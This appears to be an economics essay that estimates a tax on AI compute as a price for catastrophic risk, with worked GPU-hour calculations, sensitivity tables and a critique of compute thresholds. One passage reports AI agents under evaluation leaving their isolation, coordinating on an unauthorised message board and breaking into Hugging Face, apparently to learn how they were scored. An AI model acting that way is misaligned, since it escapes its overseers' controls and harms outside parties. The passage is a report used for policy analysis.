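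William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and well-being has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that the second condition has absurd consequences, because it implies that a society would spend trillions of dollars to deflect an asteroid no matter how tiny the chance of a collision. People don't behave like this, since they take small risks of death every day for modest rewards.

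In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner reviewed the criticisms of Weitzman's model. He thought economists could extend the model to answer the objections to fat tails, but that the objection to unlimited losses of well-being was sound. Even if each person's loss is finite, economists still have to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society, and Millner showed that some reasonable-looking ways of combining individuals' well-being make it infinitely bad. He also thought the usual formulas were poorly suited to disasters that change the size of the population, and proposed one that gives catastrophes less weight.

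The VSL supports Nordhaus on the main point, because someone who takes a slightly riskier job for an extra $1,410 a year is treating their own death as a finite loss. If extinction is the worst outcome and costs $10^16, the expected loss can't exceed the probability of catastrophe times $10^16, no matter how fat the tail is.

If an estimator adds future people without discounting, the loss figure depends on the largest population they are willing to consider, much as Weitzman's answer depended on his minimum level of consumption. Suppose they give a 1% chance to a future with 10^20 people, because humanity might settle other planets. The expected number is then 10^18, ten thousand times the 100 trillion who might live on Earth. A 0.1% chance of 10^22 people would add 10^19, which is ten times as many.

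## Calculating a rate per GPU-hour and per chip

The illustrative calculation below uses published hardware figures. Its values for risk and loss are judgements on which informed people differ by orders of magnitude.

### Choosing the inputs

The calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds half a percentage point of risk. This is a little below the 0.8 points that follow from Cotra's anchors and a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the experts who answer 10% are often counting disasters short of extinction. The calculation also assumes a loss of $10^16, roughly the value of everyone now alive, and a largest training run of 10^27 operations. The run size is a round number because outsiders have little data on the closed models that companies have trained since early 2025.

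The calculation for the chip uses the earlier figure of 1.8 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, which is an H100 running at half its rated speed. At 35% of its rated speed, it would do 1.25 × 10^18.

A run of 10^27 operations then takes about 560 million GPU-hours. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. That many chips could finish the run in two weeks, so a large developer could easily do a run of the assumed size.

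For comparison with the tax, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Rental prices have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100 earlier in the year, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% since January. A change of that size barely affects the comparison, as shown below.

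### The rate for one GPU-hour

1. At a size of 560 million GPU-hours, one more hour adds 0.005 ÷ (2.303 × 560 million) to the probability of extinction, or about 3.9 in a trillion.
2. Multiplying by $10^16 gives about $39,000 per GPU-hour.

This hourly rate is 14,000 times the price of renting the chip for an hour. At the 35% use rate it is $27,000, because a chip running below full speed adds less compute to the run.

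A 3.9-in-a-trillion chance of killing 8.12 billion people is 0.03 expected deaths per GPU-hour, so these inputs imply one expected death for roughly every 30 hours that a single chip spends extending the largest run. If that result is absurd, at least one input is wrong, most likely the half a percentage point of risk or the logarithmic curve behind the 2.303.

The $39,000 rate applies only to the first GPU-hours beyond the record. A developer that went from 10^27 to 10^28 operations would use 5 billion extra GPU-hours and add half a percentage point of risk, valued at $50 trillion, for an average of $10,000 per GPU-hour.

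For extinction, the adjustment to the basic formula for the developer's own share of the loss is too small to matter. The adjustment for an untaxed rival matters more, because the rate falls to about $20,000 if the rival would bring about half the effect anyway.

### A charge on the chip

Five years of continuous use is about 44,000 hours. At $39,000 an hour, the charge on a chip that costs about $30,000 comes to $1.7 billion.

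This assumes that the largest training run stays at 10^27 operations for five years, which is unlikely. On the logarithmic curve, an extra hour adds less risk as the largest run grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs are growing four- to fivefold a year. With fourfold growth a year, the five-year charge falls to about $250 million, and three-quarters of it comes from the first year. Multiplying today's hourly rate by the chip's lifetime would overstate the charge about sevenfold.

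Even the $250 million figure applies only to a chip that spends all its time on the largest run. Few chips do, and a government taxing chips at the point of sale can't tell which ones will.

### The risk that ordinary prices imply

The sum can also start from a tax and find the risk that would justify it:

break-even risk per tenfold = tax per hour × 2.303 × GPU-hours in the run ÷ loss figure

If the tax equaled the rental price of $2.74, doubling the cost of a GPU-hour, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 2.9 million. Using the advertised price instead gives 1 in 2.2 million. The lowest estimate from combining Cotra's anchors with a 1% chance of catastrophe was 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250, which is more than two thousand times the break-even risk at the rental price.

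Suppose a government taxes each chip at $7,500, a quarter of its price. Over five years, the tax comes to 17 cents an hour, or 6% of the rental price, and implies a risk per tenfold of about 2 in 100 million. If the chip lasts six years, the useful life that Asianet Newsable mentions, the tax is 14 cents an hour and the implied risk is lower. Allowing for fourfold growth in the largest run raises the implied risk to about 1 in 7 million.

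So a tax that chip buyers would consider heavy matches a risk that hardly anyone in the surveys would call realistic. A smaller loss figure or a risk curve that is almost flat at today's sizes could also justify a modest rate. But anyone who accepts the logarithmic curve, the $10^16 loss and a 25% chip tax as the full price of catastrophic risk must also accept a risk of about 2 in 100 million.

### An average rate, and why it is so much lower

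A quicker calculation starts from total risk. If AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, which adds up to about 7% by 2100, the expected loss is $10 trillion a year.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were operating, because data centres take months to install new chips. Sixteen million chips running all year provide 140 billion GPU-hours. Dividing $10 trillion by that gives $71 per GPU-hour. Counting all 20 million gives $57.

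This is 26 times the rental price but about 1/550 of the $39,000 from the marginal calculation. Most of the gap arises because the marginal calculation divides the risk by the 560 million hours in one training run, while the average calculation divides it by all the hours the world's chips run in a year, which is 250 times as many. The remaining factor of about two comes from the amount of risk. Doubling the run at the current slope would add 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the year.

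Those two risk assumptions don't quite agree. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, that is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At half a percentage point of risk per tenfold increase, this growth adds 0.3 percentage points of risk a year, three times the 0.1 assumed. With 0.3, the average rate is about $215 and the gap narrows to a factor of 180.

The marginal rate is the right one for a developer deciding how large to make a record run. Charging it on every GPU-hour in the world would raise $5.5 quadrillion a year, which would be the correct total only if the chance of extinction were 55% a year. The average rate of $71 an hour is too low for a record run. The developer of the 10^27 run would pay $40 billion, enough to cover a risk of only 4 in a million.

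Even if every GPU-hour carried the same risk, the average would go out of date quickly. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it triples again in 2026 and the annual risk stays at 0.1%, the average falls from $71 to $24 because people bought more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers use under half of the total. If instead only their chips carry the risk, the $71 average more than doubles.

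### Changing one input at a time

In the table, each row changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values, which together give $39,000.

| Input | Low case | Middle case | High case | Rate per GPU-hour, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss figure | $10^14 | $10^16 | $1.1 × 10^17 | $390 to $430,000 |
| Risk per tenfold, in points | 0.08 | 0.5 | 12.5 | $6,300 to $980,000 |
| Largest run, in operations | 10^28 | 10^27 | 10^26 | $3,900 to $390,000 |
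| Share of rated speed | 35% | 50% | 100% | $27,000 to $78,000 |

The low loss figure comes from the earlier example in which only one catastrophe in a hundred causes extinction, and the high figure values every life at the American rate. The low and high risks are the lowest and highest results of combining a compute forecast with a chance of catastrophe.

The rate depends most on the loss figure, which changes it by a factor of more than 1,000 even though the table counts only people now alive. Counting every future life for a million years without discounting would raise the loss to $4.2 × 10^20 and the rate to $1.6 billion per GPU-hour. No plausible change to the risk could raise the rate that much, since a probability can't exceed one.

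The risk per tenfold comes next, with a factor of about 150. The chip's speed matters least. Even careful measurement of how busy H100s are will improve the estimate by less than a factor of three, although a careless choice of speed can cause a larger error.

The shape of the risk curve can't be shown as a low-to-high row, because changing it can reduce the tax to zero. The linear curve adds half a point of risk per tenfold increase in compute, or two points between 10^26 and 10^30 operations. At 10^27, the rate is $360 on the linear curve and $7,100 on the S-shaped curve that adds the same two points. On the step curve, the rate is zero until the threshold.

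Setting all four inputs to their low values gives $4.30 per GPU-hour, which is still more than the rental price. Setting them all high gives about $210 million. Both extremes are unlikely, since they require every input to be wrong in the same direction. On the linear curve, the four low values give only 40 cents, about 15% of the rental price, which a legislature might consider a normal tax. A rate this low requires a small loss, a small risk and a nearly flat curve.

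### Asking experts, as Pindyck did for carbon

Climate economists also had to price a pollutant whose worst effects nobody has observed. They usually run a large model of the climate and the economy twice, once with an extra ton of carbon dioxide, and measure the difference in damage. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, argues that the damage equations in these models have little basis in theory or data, so the estimates depend on the modeller's own opinion. He proposed asking many experts directly.

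He emailed 6,833 authors of highly cited climate research. About 1,000 responded, and he kept 534 after discarding incomplete, incoherent and outlying answers. He asked them:

- how fast emissions would grow if governments took no further steps;
- how likely climate change was to cut world GDP in 50 years' time by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%;
- what growth rate of emissions would bring the chance of a 20% loss close to zero;
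- what discount rate to use.

The average cost of carbon is then the present value of the loss avoided, divided by the total cut in emissions needed to avoid it. In Pindyck's worked example, emissions would otherwise grow by 2% a year, and shrinking them by 2% a year removes the two worst outcomes. Removing those outcomes is worth $89 trillion and requires cutting emissions by a total of 1.10 trillion tons, so the average cost is $81 a ton.

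He chose an average because no expert can say what would happen if the world emitted one ton less today. Nor can an expert say what would happen if the world used one GPU-hour less. An average is also less sensitive to the discount rate. When he raises the rate from 2.5% to 6%, the value of the avoided loss falls 27-fold, but the discounted total of future emission cuts shrinks too, so the cost per ton falls only from $121 to $65.

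A version for AI could ask experts how likely extinction is over some period if compute grows as expected, and how slowly compute would have to grow to prevent it. Suppose the world starts with 16 million H100-equivalents and, without a new policy, would double them every year for five years. This is slower than the recent tripling, which Epoch AI doubts can last. The calculation uses the number of chips at the end of each year and sets the loss from extinction at $10^16. Three imaginary experts might answer as follows.

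| Expert | Chance of extinction on the expected path | Yearly growth in compute that would prevent it | GPU-hours avoided | Average cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | None | 8.0 trillion | $13 |
| B | 5% | 50% | 5.9 trillion | $84 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 3.0 trillion | $660 |

Expert C gets the highest rate partly because they are the most optimistic about how well a slowdown would work. If a slight slowdown is enough, each avoided hour of compute removes more of the risk.

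Pindyck's formula adds up discounted emissions over an infinite future, so the total is finite only if emissions grow more slowly than the discount rate. This holds for emissions growing at 2% a year but not for compute that doubles every year, so the AI version stops after five years. A later end date would include far more GPU-hours.

The word "prevent" is also a problem. Some of Pindyck's respondents may have doubted that any cut in emissions could rule out a 20% loss. Many AI experts would doubt that limiting compute could rule out a catastrophe, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and holding the stock of chips constant might only delay a catastrophe. It would be better to ask how much a particular slowdown would reduce the risk. If halving the growth of compute would cut the chance from 10% to 7%, the numerator is three percentage points.

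Pindyck's estimates ranged from about $80 to $300 a ton, while US government estimates at the time were roughly $40. Climate scientists' answers implied an average of $316 a ton, and economists' answers implied $174. When he included only respondents who were confident in their probabilities, the cost fell by about half. He declined to name a single figure because the choice between $80 and $200 depends on whose expertise to trust.

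He also worried that people with strong views were more likely to respond, and that some might exaggerate. Even without exaggeration, errors could raise the average, because a respondent can overstate a small probability by a lot but can't give an estimate below zero. An AI survey would probably have the same problems.

Howard and Sylvan (2016) objected to an earlier version of Pindyck's proposal. They would keep the climate models and use experts' answers to set the models' parameters. There is less existing modeling to keep for AI, but Pinter's economic model could take its numbers from a survey of human experts instead of from the language models he asked.

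The costs for the three imaginary experts are all far below $39,000 because the method spreads the risk over all the world's compute. Pindyck defends using an average cost to guide policy over decades, and notes that the marginal cost gives the correct tax today only if emissions follow the best possible path from now on. His defence works for carbon, where a ton does the same harm whoever emits it, but it is weaker for compute if a few record training runs carry most of the risk.

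### Mistakes to look for in other estimates

Each of these mistakes produces a number that looks reasonable on its own. The sizes refer to the middle case.

- **Using an average as a marginal rate.** This turns $39,000 into $71. The sign of it is a total risk divided by all the world's chips, followed by a claim about what one more training run should pay.
- **Using peak speed as actual speed.** Assuming that the chip reaches its full rated speed doubles the rate to $78,000. Nvidia's datasheet also lists a speed twice as high, 1,979 trillion operations a second, which applies only to sparse data, meaning data full of zeros that the chip can skip. Using that one doubles the rate again to about $155,000. The opposite mistake is to use the speed of the chip's general-purpose circuits, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* does, which gives about $5,200.
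- **Setting one country's loss against the world's compute.** With only the American share of the loss, $4.7 quadrillion, the average falls from $71 to $34. This is a correct estimate of the harm to Americans from an average GPU-hour anywhere, but it leaves out everyone else. Dividing the whole world's loss by one country's chips is wrong in the other direction, and doubles the average if that country has half of them.
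- **Charging every run as if it were the first.** If ten companies each pay in full for the same tenfold increase, the government collects $500 trillion for a risk worth $50 trillion.
- **Treating all H100-equivalents as alike.** Epoch AI converts other chips by their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic and warns that the result is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and software. The conversion works best for training. A tax on inference that used it would overcharge chips whose memory is slow for their rated speed.
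- **Mixing up percentages and logarithms.** Entering half a percentage point as 0.5 instead of 0.005 makes the rate 100 times too high, at $3.9 million. Leaving out the 2.303 gives $90,000, which is harder to notice.

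## Checking whether compute tracks danger

A rate per GPU-hour charges the same for an hour spent training a bank's chatbot as for an hour spent training a model that designs viruses. Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a government taxes in place of the harm itself. Faivre and Cen warn that a poor proxy leaves some harmful activity too cheap and makes some useful activity too expensive. Economists have worked out how much of a tax's benefit is lost this way, at least for harms they can measure.

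### The best single rate

Drivers on a crowded road impose different costs on each other but usually pay the same toll. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that the best single toll is a weighted average of those costs, where each driver's weight is how much they cut back when the price rises:

best single rate = sum of (harm per unit × response to price) ÷ sum of responses

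A driver who ignores the toll gets no weight, however much harm they do, because charging them changes nothing.

Here are five models with invented numbers.

| Model | Training compute (10^26 operations) | Expected harm | Harm per 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest general model | 8 | $100 million | $12.5 million |
| Large general model with strict safeguards | 6 | $40 million | $6.7 million |
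| Medium model whose agents have wide permissions | 4 | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| Small chatbot | 2 | $10 million | $5 million |
| Biology design model | 0.01 | $50 million | $5 billion |

If each developer's harm is proportional to its own compute and a tax leads all five to cut compute by the same percentage, the best single rate is total harm divided by total compute, or $12.5 million per 10^26 operations. At that rate, the biology developer would pay $125,000 in tax for $50 million of harm. Compute is such a small part of its costs that it may not cut back at all. It would then drop out of the average, and the best rate would fall to $10 million per 10^26 operations, although the biology model would be as dangerous as before.

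Diamond also found that the rule can fail when one person's use affects another's. Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of MIT teaching notes on the paper, gives an example with two drivers, one who cares about the price and one who cares about congestion. A toll pushes the first driver off the road, and the second responds to the lighter traffic by driving more and doing more harm. The best toll in that example is zero, even though both drivers harm each other. Similarly, when chips are in short supply, a tax could drive universities and small firms out of the market and let a rich developer that is hardly affected by the price get the chips they gave up.

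### How much of the gain a proxy tax captures

The other result compares a proxy tax with an ideal one. Suppose a regulator knew the harm from each product and fitted a straight line relating harm to the quantity it can tax. The line's R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line explains. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, proved that, under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the ideal tax's welfare gain that a tax following this line captures. Both gains are measured relative to charging every product the same amount.

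To apply this to the five models, we treat each row as a type of model that developers can train more or fewer of, and assume that all five types respond equally to price. The best line is a charge of $24 million per model plus $6.5 million per 10^26 operations. A real compute tax would have no fixed fee, and without one the best rate is $10.5 million per 10^26 operations.

| Model | Ideal charge ($ million) | Same fee for all | Fee plus compute rate | Compute rate only |
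|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest general model | 100 | 50 | 76 | 84 |
| Large, strict safeguards | 40 | 50 | 63 | 63 |
| Medium, wide permissions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Small chatbot | 10 | 50 | 37 | 21 |
| Biology design model | 50 | 50 | 24 | 0.1 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0 | 4,200 | 2,510 | 3,460 |
| Share of possible gain | 100% | 0% | 40% | 18% |

The welfare loss is proportional to the sum of squared errors, so one large error adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same total. The line with a fixed fee has an R² of 0.40. Without the biology model it would be 0.80, so including one small, dangerous model halves the value of the proxy.

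The percentages in the bottom row leave out the gain from the equal fee itself. Compared with no tax, a $50 million fee on every model captures 75% of the possible gain, and the compute rate without a fee captures 79%. Both figures depend on the regulator getting the average right. If responses to the tax follow a straight line, charging every model twice its harm would do as much damage as charging nothing. R² measures only how well a tax sorts models once the level is right, so it can't be used to judge whether $39,000 per GPU-hour is the right level.

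Car taxes show how much the choice of proxy can matter. In the 2018 working paper, Jacobsen and colleagues studied American fuel-economy rules, which in effect tax a car for the petrol it uses per mile. Cars with the same rating emit very different amounts of carbon over their lives because some models last for many more miles than others, and the R² between rating and lifetime emissions was only 0.29. Errors in the laboratory test for fuel economy mattered little, and rules based on an older, less accurate test still captured over 95% of the gain. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best possible petrol tax would remove less than a third of the welfare loss from vehicle pollution.

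Nobody can run this regression for AI catastrophes, because there are no measured harms to regress on compute. The links between compute and harm still allow a rough estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain in which compute is correlated with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each link were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or 0.51, and the R² about 0.26. With correlations of 0.9, the R² would be 0.53. So even if each link is strong, compute could be about as weak a proxy as the fuel-economy rating.

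The R² result also assumes that a product's harm per unit stays the same when the tax changes, and that the errors in the tax are unrelated to how readily buyers switch between products. AI developers can switch from an overtaxed large run to an undertaxed smaller one. When the tax is too high on one product and too low on a close substitute, the R² overstates what the tax achieves.

### Algorithms that need less compute

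Compute predicts capability well among models built the same way, like those in Whitfill and colleagues' two families. It predicts capability less well across developers and over time, mainly because algorithms improve.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) cites a similar figure of nine months. At the central estimate, a model that needed 10^27 operations at one date might need 3.6 × 10^26 a year later, and the total paid under a fixed tax per operation would fall by almost two-thirds for the same capability.

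The tax might also speed this up. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American export controls on advanced chips pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to train and run models with fewer operations, and that its models then performed about as well as the leading ones at a fraction of the cost. The paper treats this as an advantage because it aims to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. If the danger comes from capability, it is a drawback, because developers would respond to a tax partly by reaching the same capability with less taxable compute. The tax would then raise harm per operation, which the R² result assumes cannot happen.

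A newer model can also take less compute to train than an older one from the same company. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable, so a tax on training operations would probably have been higher for the weaker model.

### Capability added after the main training run

Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. They then improve the model with fine-tuning on narrower data and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a general model was about 14%.

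That advice looks weaker now. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. A tax that counted only pre-training would miss about half of such a run and give developers a reason to shift more of the work to reinforcement learning.

Counting all training compute still underestimates the risk from later training stages that use little compute but greatly improve the model. Pistillo and colleagues report that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. On the logarithmic curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds half a percentage point of risk, that improvement would add 0.35 to 0.74 points, or $35 trillion to $74 trillion in expected cost if extinction costs $10^16. If the techniques used 1% more compute, the estimate based on compute alone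 would rise by only about $0.2 trillion.

Heim and Koessler doubt that such techniques let a model overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If every developer has access to the same improvements, the ranking of models stays roughly the same. A stable ranking is enough for a rule that targets the largest models, but setting a tax requires measuring the whole increase in risk.

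Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each question, for instance by letting it reason at length or choosing the best of many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this could lift a model trained below a regulatory threshold to the level of models above it. It reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, where performance kept improving as compute per task rose 10,000-fold. However, a GPT-4-level model might not be able to use 100,000 times the usual compute effectively without substantial new research.

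Dangerous use could take very little compute. If an ordinary chatbot exchange takes 8 × 10^14 operations, one that uses 10,000 times as much takes 8 × 10^18, or about 4.4 hours on one H100. Someone who asked 5,000 such questions while planning an attack would use 22,000 GPU-hours, costing about $60,000 at the October rental price. A training run of 10^27 operations uses 25,000 times as much compute. A tax on all compute would cover the attacker's use, which a tax on training would miss, but a rate high enough to deter the attacker would also fall on every ordinary user.

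Developers can also copy much of a large model's ability into a small one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's answers. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 along with six smaller models trained on R1's output. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models among the ways to get comparable capability with much less compute, possibly while staying below a threshold.

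It isn't clear who should pay for the risk from a distilled copy. If copies follow every large model, the rate for the large run should include their risk, and charging the copies as well would count the same harm twice. But the number of copies depends partly on the first developer, which can restrict copying by keeping its model's parameters private and limiting access. If it publishes them, anyone can adapt them and it can't take them back. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute and create very different amounts of risk.

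### Small models with dangerous specialities

Some models are dangerous because of what they specialise in. Biological design tools, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. Data quality matters more for these tools than for chatbots, and there is little research on how their abilities grow with compute. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked in the laboratory. Those viruses don't infect people. Training the models took a small fraction of the compute used to train a leading chatbot.

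President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A run of that size takes about 56,000 GPU-hours and costs about $150,000 to rent. Its developer would pay nothing under a charge for breaking the overall compute record.

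A government could set a higher rate for biology models, just as the order set a lower threshold for them. Pistillo and colleagues see practical problems with any such separate category. An inspector might not be able to verify how much biological data went into a model, and lawmakers would have to define how much makes it a biology model. Misclassifying a model matters more when the rates for the two categories are very different.

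### The same model in different hands

Harm also depends on what a model can access. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored.

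If each agent had used the equivalent of one H100 for all three days, they would have used about 86,000 GPU-hours in total. That is less than 1/6,000 of the compute in a run of 10^27 operations. Training compute was the same before and after the break-in, and better isolation might have prevented the break-in without changing the training compute or the agents' compute.

Compute still mattered, because the agents needed hacking ability to break in, and that ability tends to come with scale. But the risk from a given model also depends on its permissions, how it is monitored and the defences of anyone it might attack. Heim and Koessler name three such influences: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious people want to use it, and how well society copes with failures. Any of these can change the harm per operation while a developer's compute stays the same.

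A compute tax gives developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because careful and careless developers pay the same for the same run. The careful developer may pay more overall, since monitoring agents and testing models also takes compute. In the five-model table, the developer of the model with strict safeguards pays $63 million at the compute rate, though the model's expected harm is $40 million.

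### The case for compute as a first filter

Many researchers who accept these limitations still want regulators to use compute, mostly through thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting or testing once a training run passes a certain size. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" but still think it is the best available way to choose which general-purpose models to examine first.

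Supporters of compute thresholds make a mostly practical argument. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, so precautions such as protecting the model from theft can be in place during training. A regulator can express the amount as a single number, and companies that rent out computers can help verify it without seeing the model's design or data. Runs that use more compute also tend to cost more, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small firms.

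Compute limits are also harder to evade than limits on test scores. With a given algorithm, a developer that cuts its compute to avoid a rule gets a weaker model, but it could train a model to score just below a limit on a known test without making it much less capable. Pistillo and colleagues add that capability test results vary with the tester and the wording of the questions, and that it is much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one.

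Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage system in which compute determines which models to evaluate and the evaluations determine what rules apply. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it doesn't.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that thresholds as governments have designed them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds depend on being able to predict which capabilities will appear at which scale. At the time, no model in use met the American threshold, so the rule rested on a belief about future models. Cohere, which published her essay, made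 a similar argument in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), but as an AI developer it had an interest in lighter rules.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents existing thresholds, since most trigger scrutiny and don't decide which models are acceptable. Their argument is stronger for filters. A filter can work even if compute correlates only loosely with danger, as long as most dangerous general-purpose models are large, and people can correct its mistakes at the next stage. Hooker's objection is stronger against a tax, because a tax has no later stage for correcting mistakes unless the law adds one.

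### From a filter to a price

A threshold only has to put a model on the right side of a line, while a tax has to match the amount of harm. In the five-model example, a threshold at 5 × 10^26 operations would correctly send the largest model for testing. It would also send the safeguarded model, which would take some staff time to test and would then pass or face light conditions. The tax overcharges the safeguarded model's developer by $23 million, with no refund.

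Heim and Koessler think that the cruder a proxy is, the less costly and less definitive the requirements based on it should be. By that rule, a crude proxy could justify a small charge, such as a fee that pays for evaluations, but not one that multiplies the price of a GPU-hour 14,000 times. They make an exception for high thresholds that affect only a few well-resourced companies, where they would accept stricter rules based on compute. That exception could also cover a tax on only the largest training runs, although a mistake would still cost a company billions of dollars.

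A tax could copy the second stage by offering refunds. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a deposit that a developer pays before training and gets back, with interest, if its model has caused no safety problems after a set period. The length of that period is a problem when disasters are rare. The developer of a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would get the refund 99 times out of 100, and a year without an accident would be little evidence that the model was harmless. A refund for passing a capability test would respond to danger more quickly, but the tax rate would then depend on the tests as much as on compute.

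Of the arguments for compute thresholds, ease of measurement applies best to a tax. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and a tax could use those records. But a tax gives developers more reason to cheat, because every hidden GPU-hour saves money, while hiding compute under a threshold helps only if it brings a run below the limit. Pistillo and colleagues expect some companies to find creative ways of counting compute, and note that there is no industry standard for measuring it.

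Developers can avoid a threshold by splitting a run into pieces. Splitting doesn't reduce the total charge under a flat rate per operation, because the charges for the pieces add up to the same amount. It does reduce the charge if the rate rises with the size of the run, as Mowshowitz proposes, and the law treats each piece as a separate run.

A threshold also exempts most computing, while a tax on chips applies to all of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips from this kind of governance, partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. A tax could likewise exempt small users, but large users would then have a reason to look small.

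*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Regulators using a fixed compute threshold would have more and more models to examine. A flat tax on compute avoids that problem because it has no threshold, but it taxes the 165th model at the same rate per operation as the first, even though later models may add little risk.

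### How often the rate would need revising

Most laws that use compute thresholds allow for updates. For example, the European Commission can change the 10^25 figure as algorithms improve. A tax would need updating too, and the risk curve determines how often.

Suppose risk depends on effective compute rather than raw operations. The next table gives the marginal rate per GPU-hour if algorithms improve threefold or sixfold a year. Threefold is near Epoch AI's central estimate, and sixfold is just above its fastest. The table uses the curves from the earlier calculation and holds the largest run at 10^27 operations, so only the algorithms change.

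| Years from now | Logarithmic, either speed | Linear, threefold | Linear, sixfold | S-shaped, threefold | S-shaped, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $39,000 | $360 | $360 | $7,100 | $7,100 |
| 1 | $39,000 | $1,080 | $2,200 | $55,000 | $140,000 |
| 2 | $39,000 | $3,200 | $13,000 | $180,000 | $48,000 |
| 3 | $39,000 | $9,700 | $78,000 | $76,000 | $1,500 |

On the linear curve, the tax rate has to rise as fast as algorithms improve. To stay within 10% of the correct rate, a government would have to revise it about once a month if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about every 19 days if they improve sixfold. If it could tolerate being wrong by a factor of two, it could wait about seven and a half months with threefold progress, or four and a half with sixfold. A tax paid once, when a chip is sold, could not be revised. With threefold progress and a chip that lasts five years,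 a linear rate fixed on the day of sale would collect about 2.3% of the correct tax over the chip's life.

The S-shaped curve is harder to follow because the rate changes direction. With threefold progress, it rises about 25-fold in two years, then falls because runs of this size are past the steep part of the curve and extra compute adds little. A government that raised the rate automatically each year would eventually charge far too much.

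On the logarithmic curve, risk rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Adding 1% to a run therefore adds the same risk whether the algorithms are good or bad, so better algorithms don't change the rate per operation for a run of a given size. This is an advantage of using the curve as a default.

A charge for breaking the compute record would still miss the risk added by better algorithms if it counted raw operations. Suppose a developer repeats a record run of 10^27 operations a year later with algorithms three times as efficient. The charge is zero because the run doesn't exceed the record. But effective compute has tripled, which is 0.48 of a tenfold increase on a log scale and adds 0.24 percentage points of risk, at a cost of $24 trillion using the middle values. With sixfold progress, the cost is $39 trillion. To cover this risk, the charge would have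 to measure the record in effective compute.

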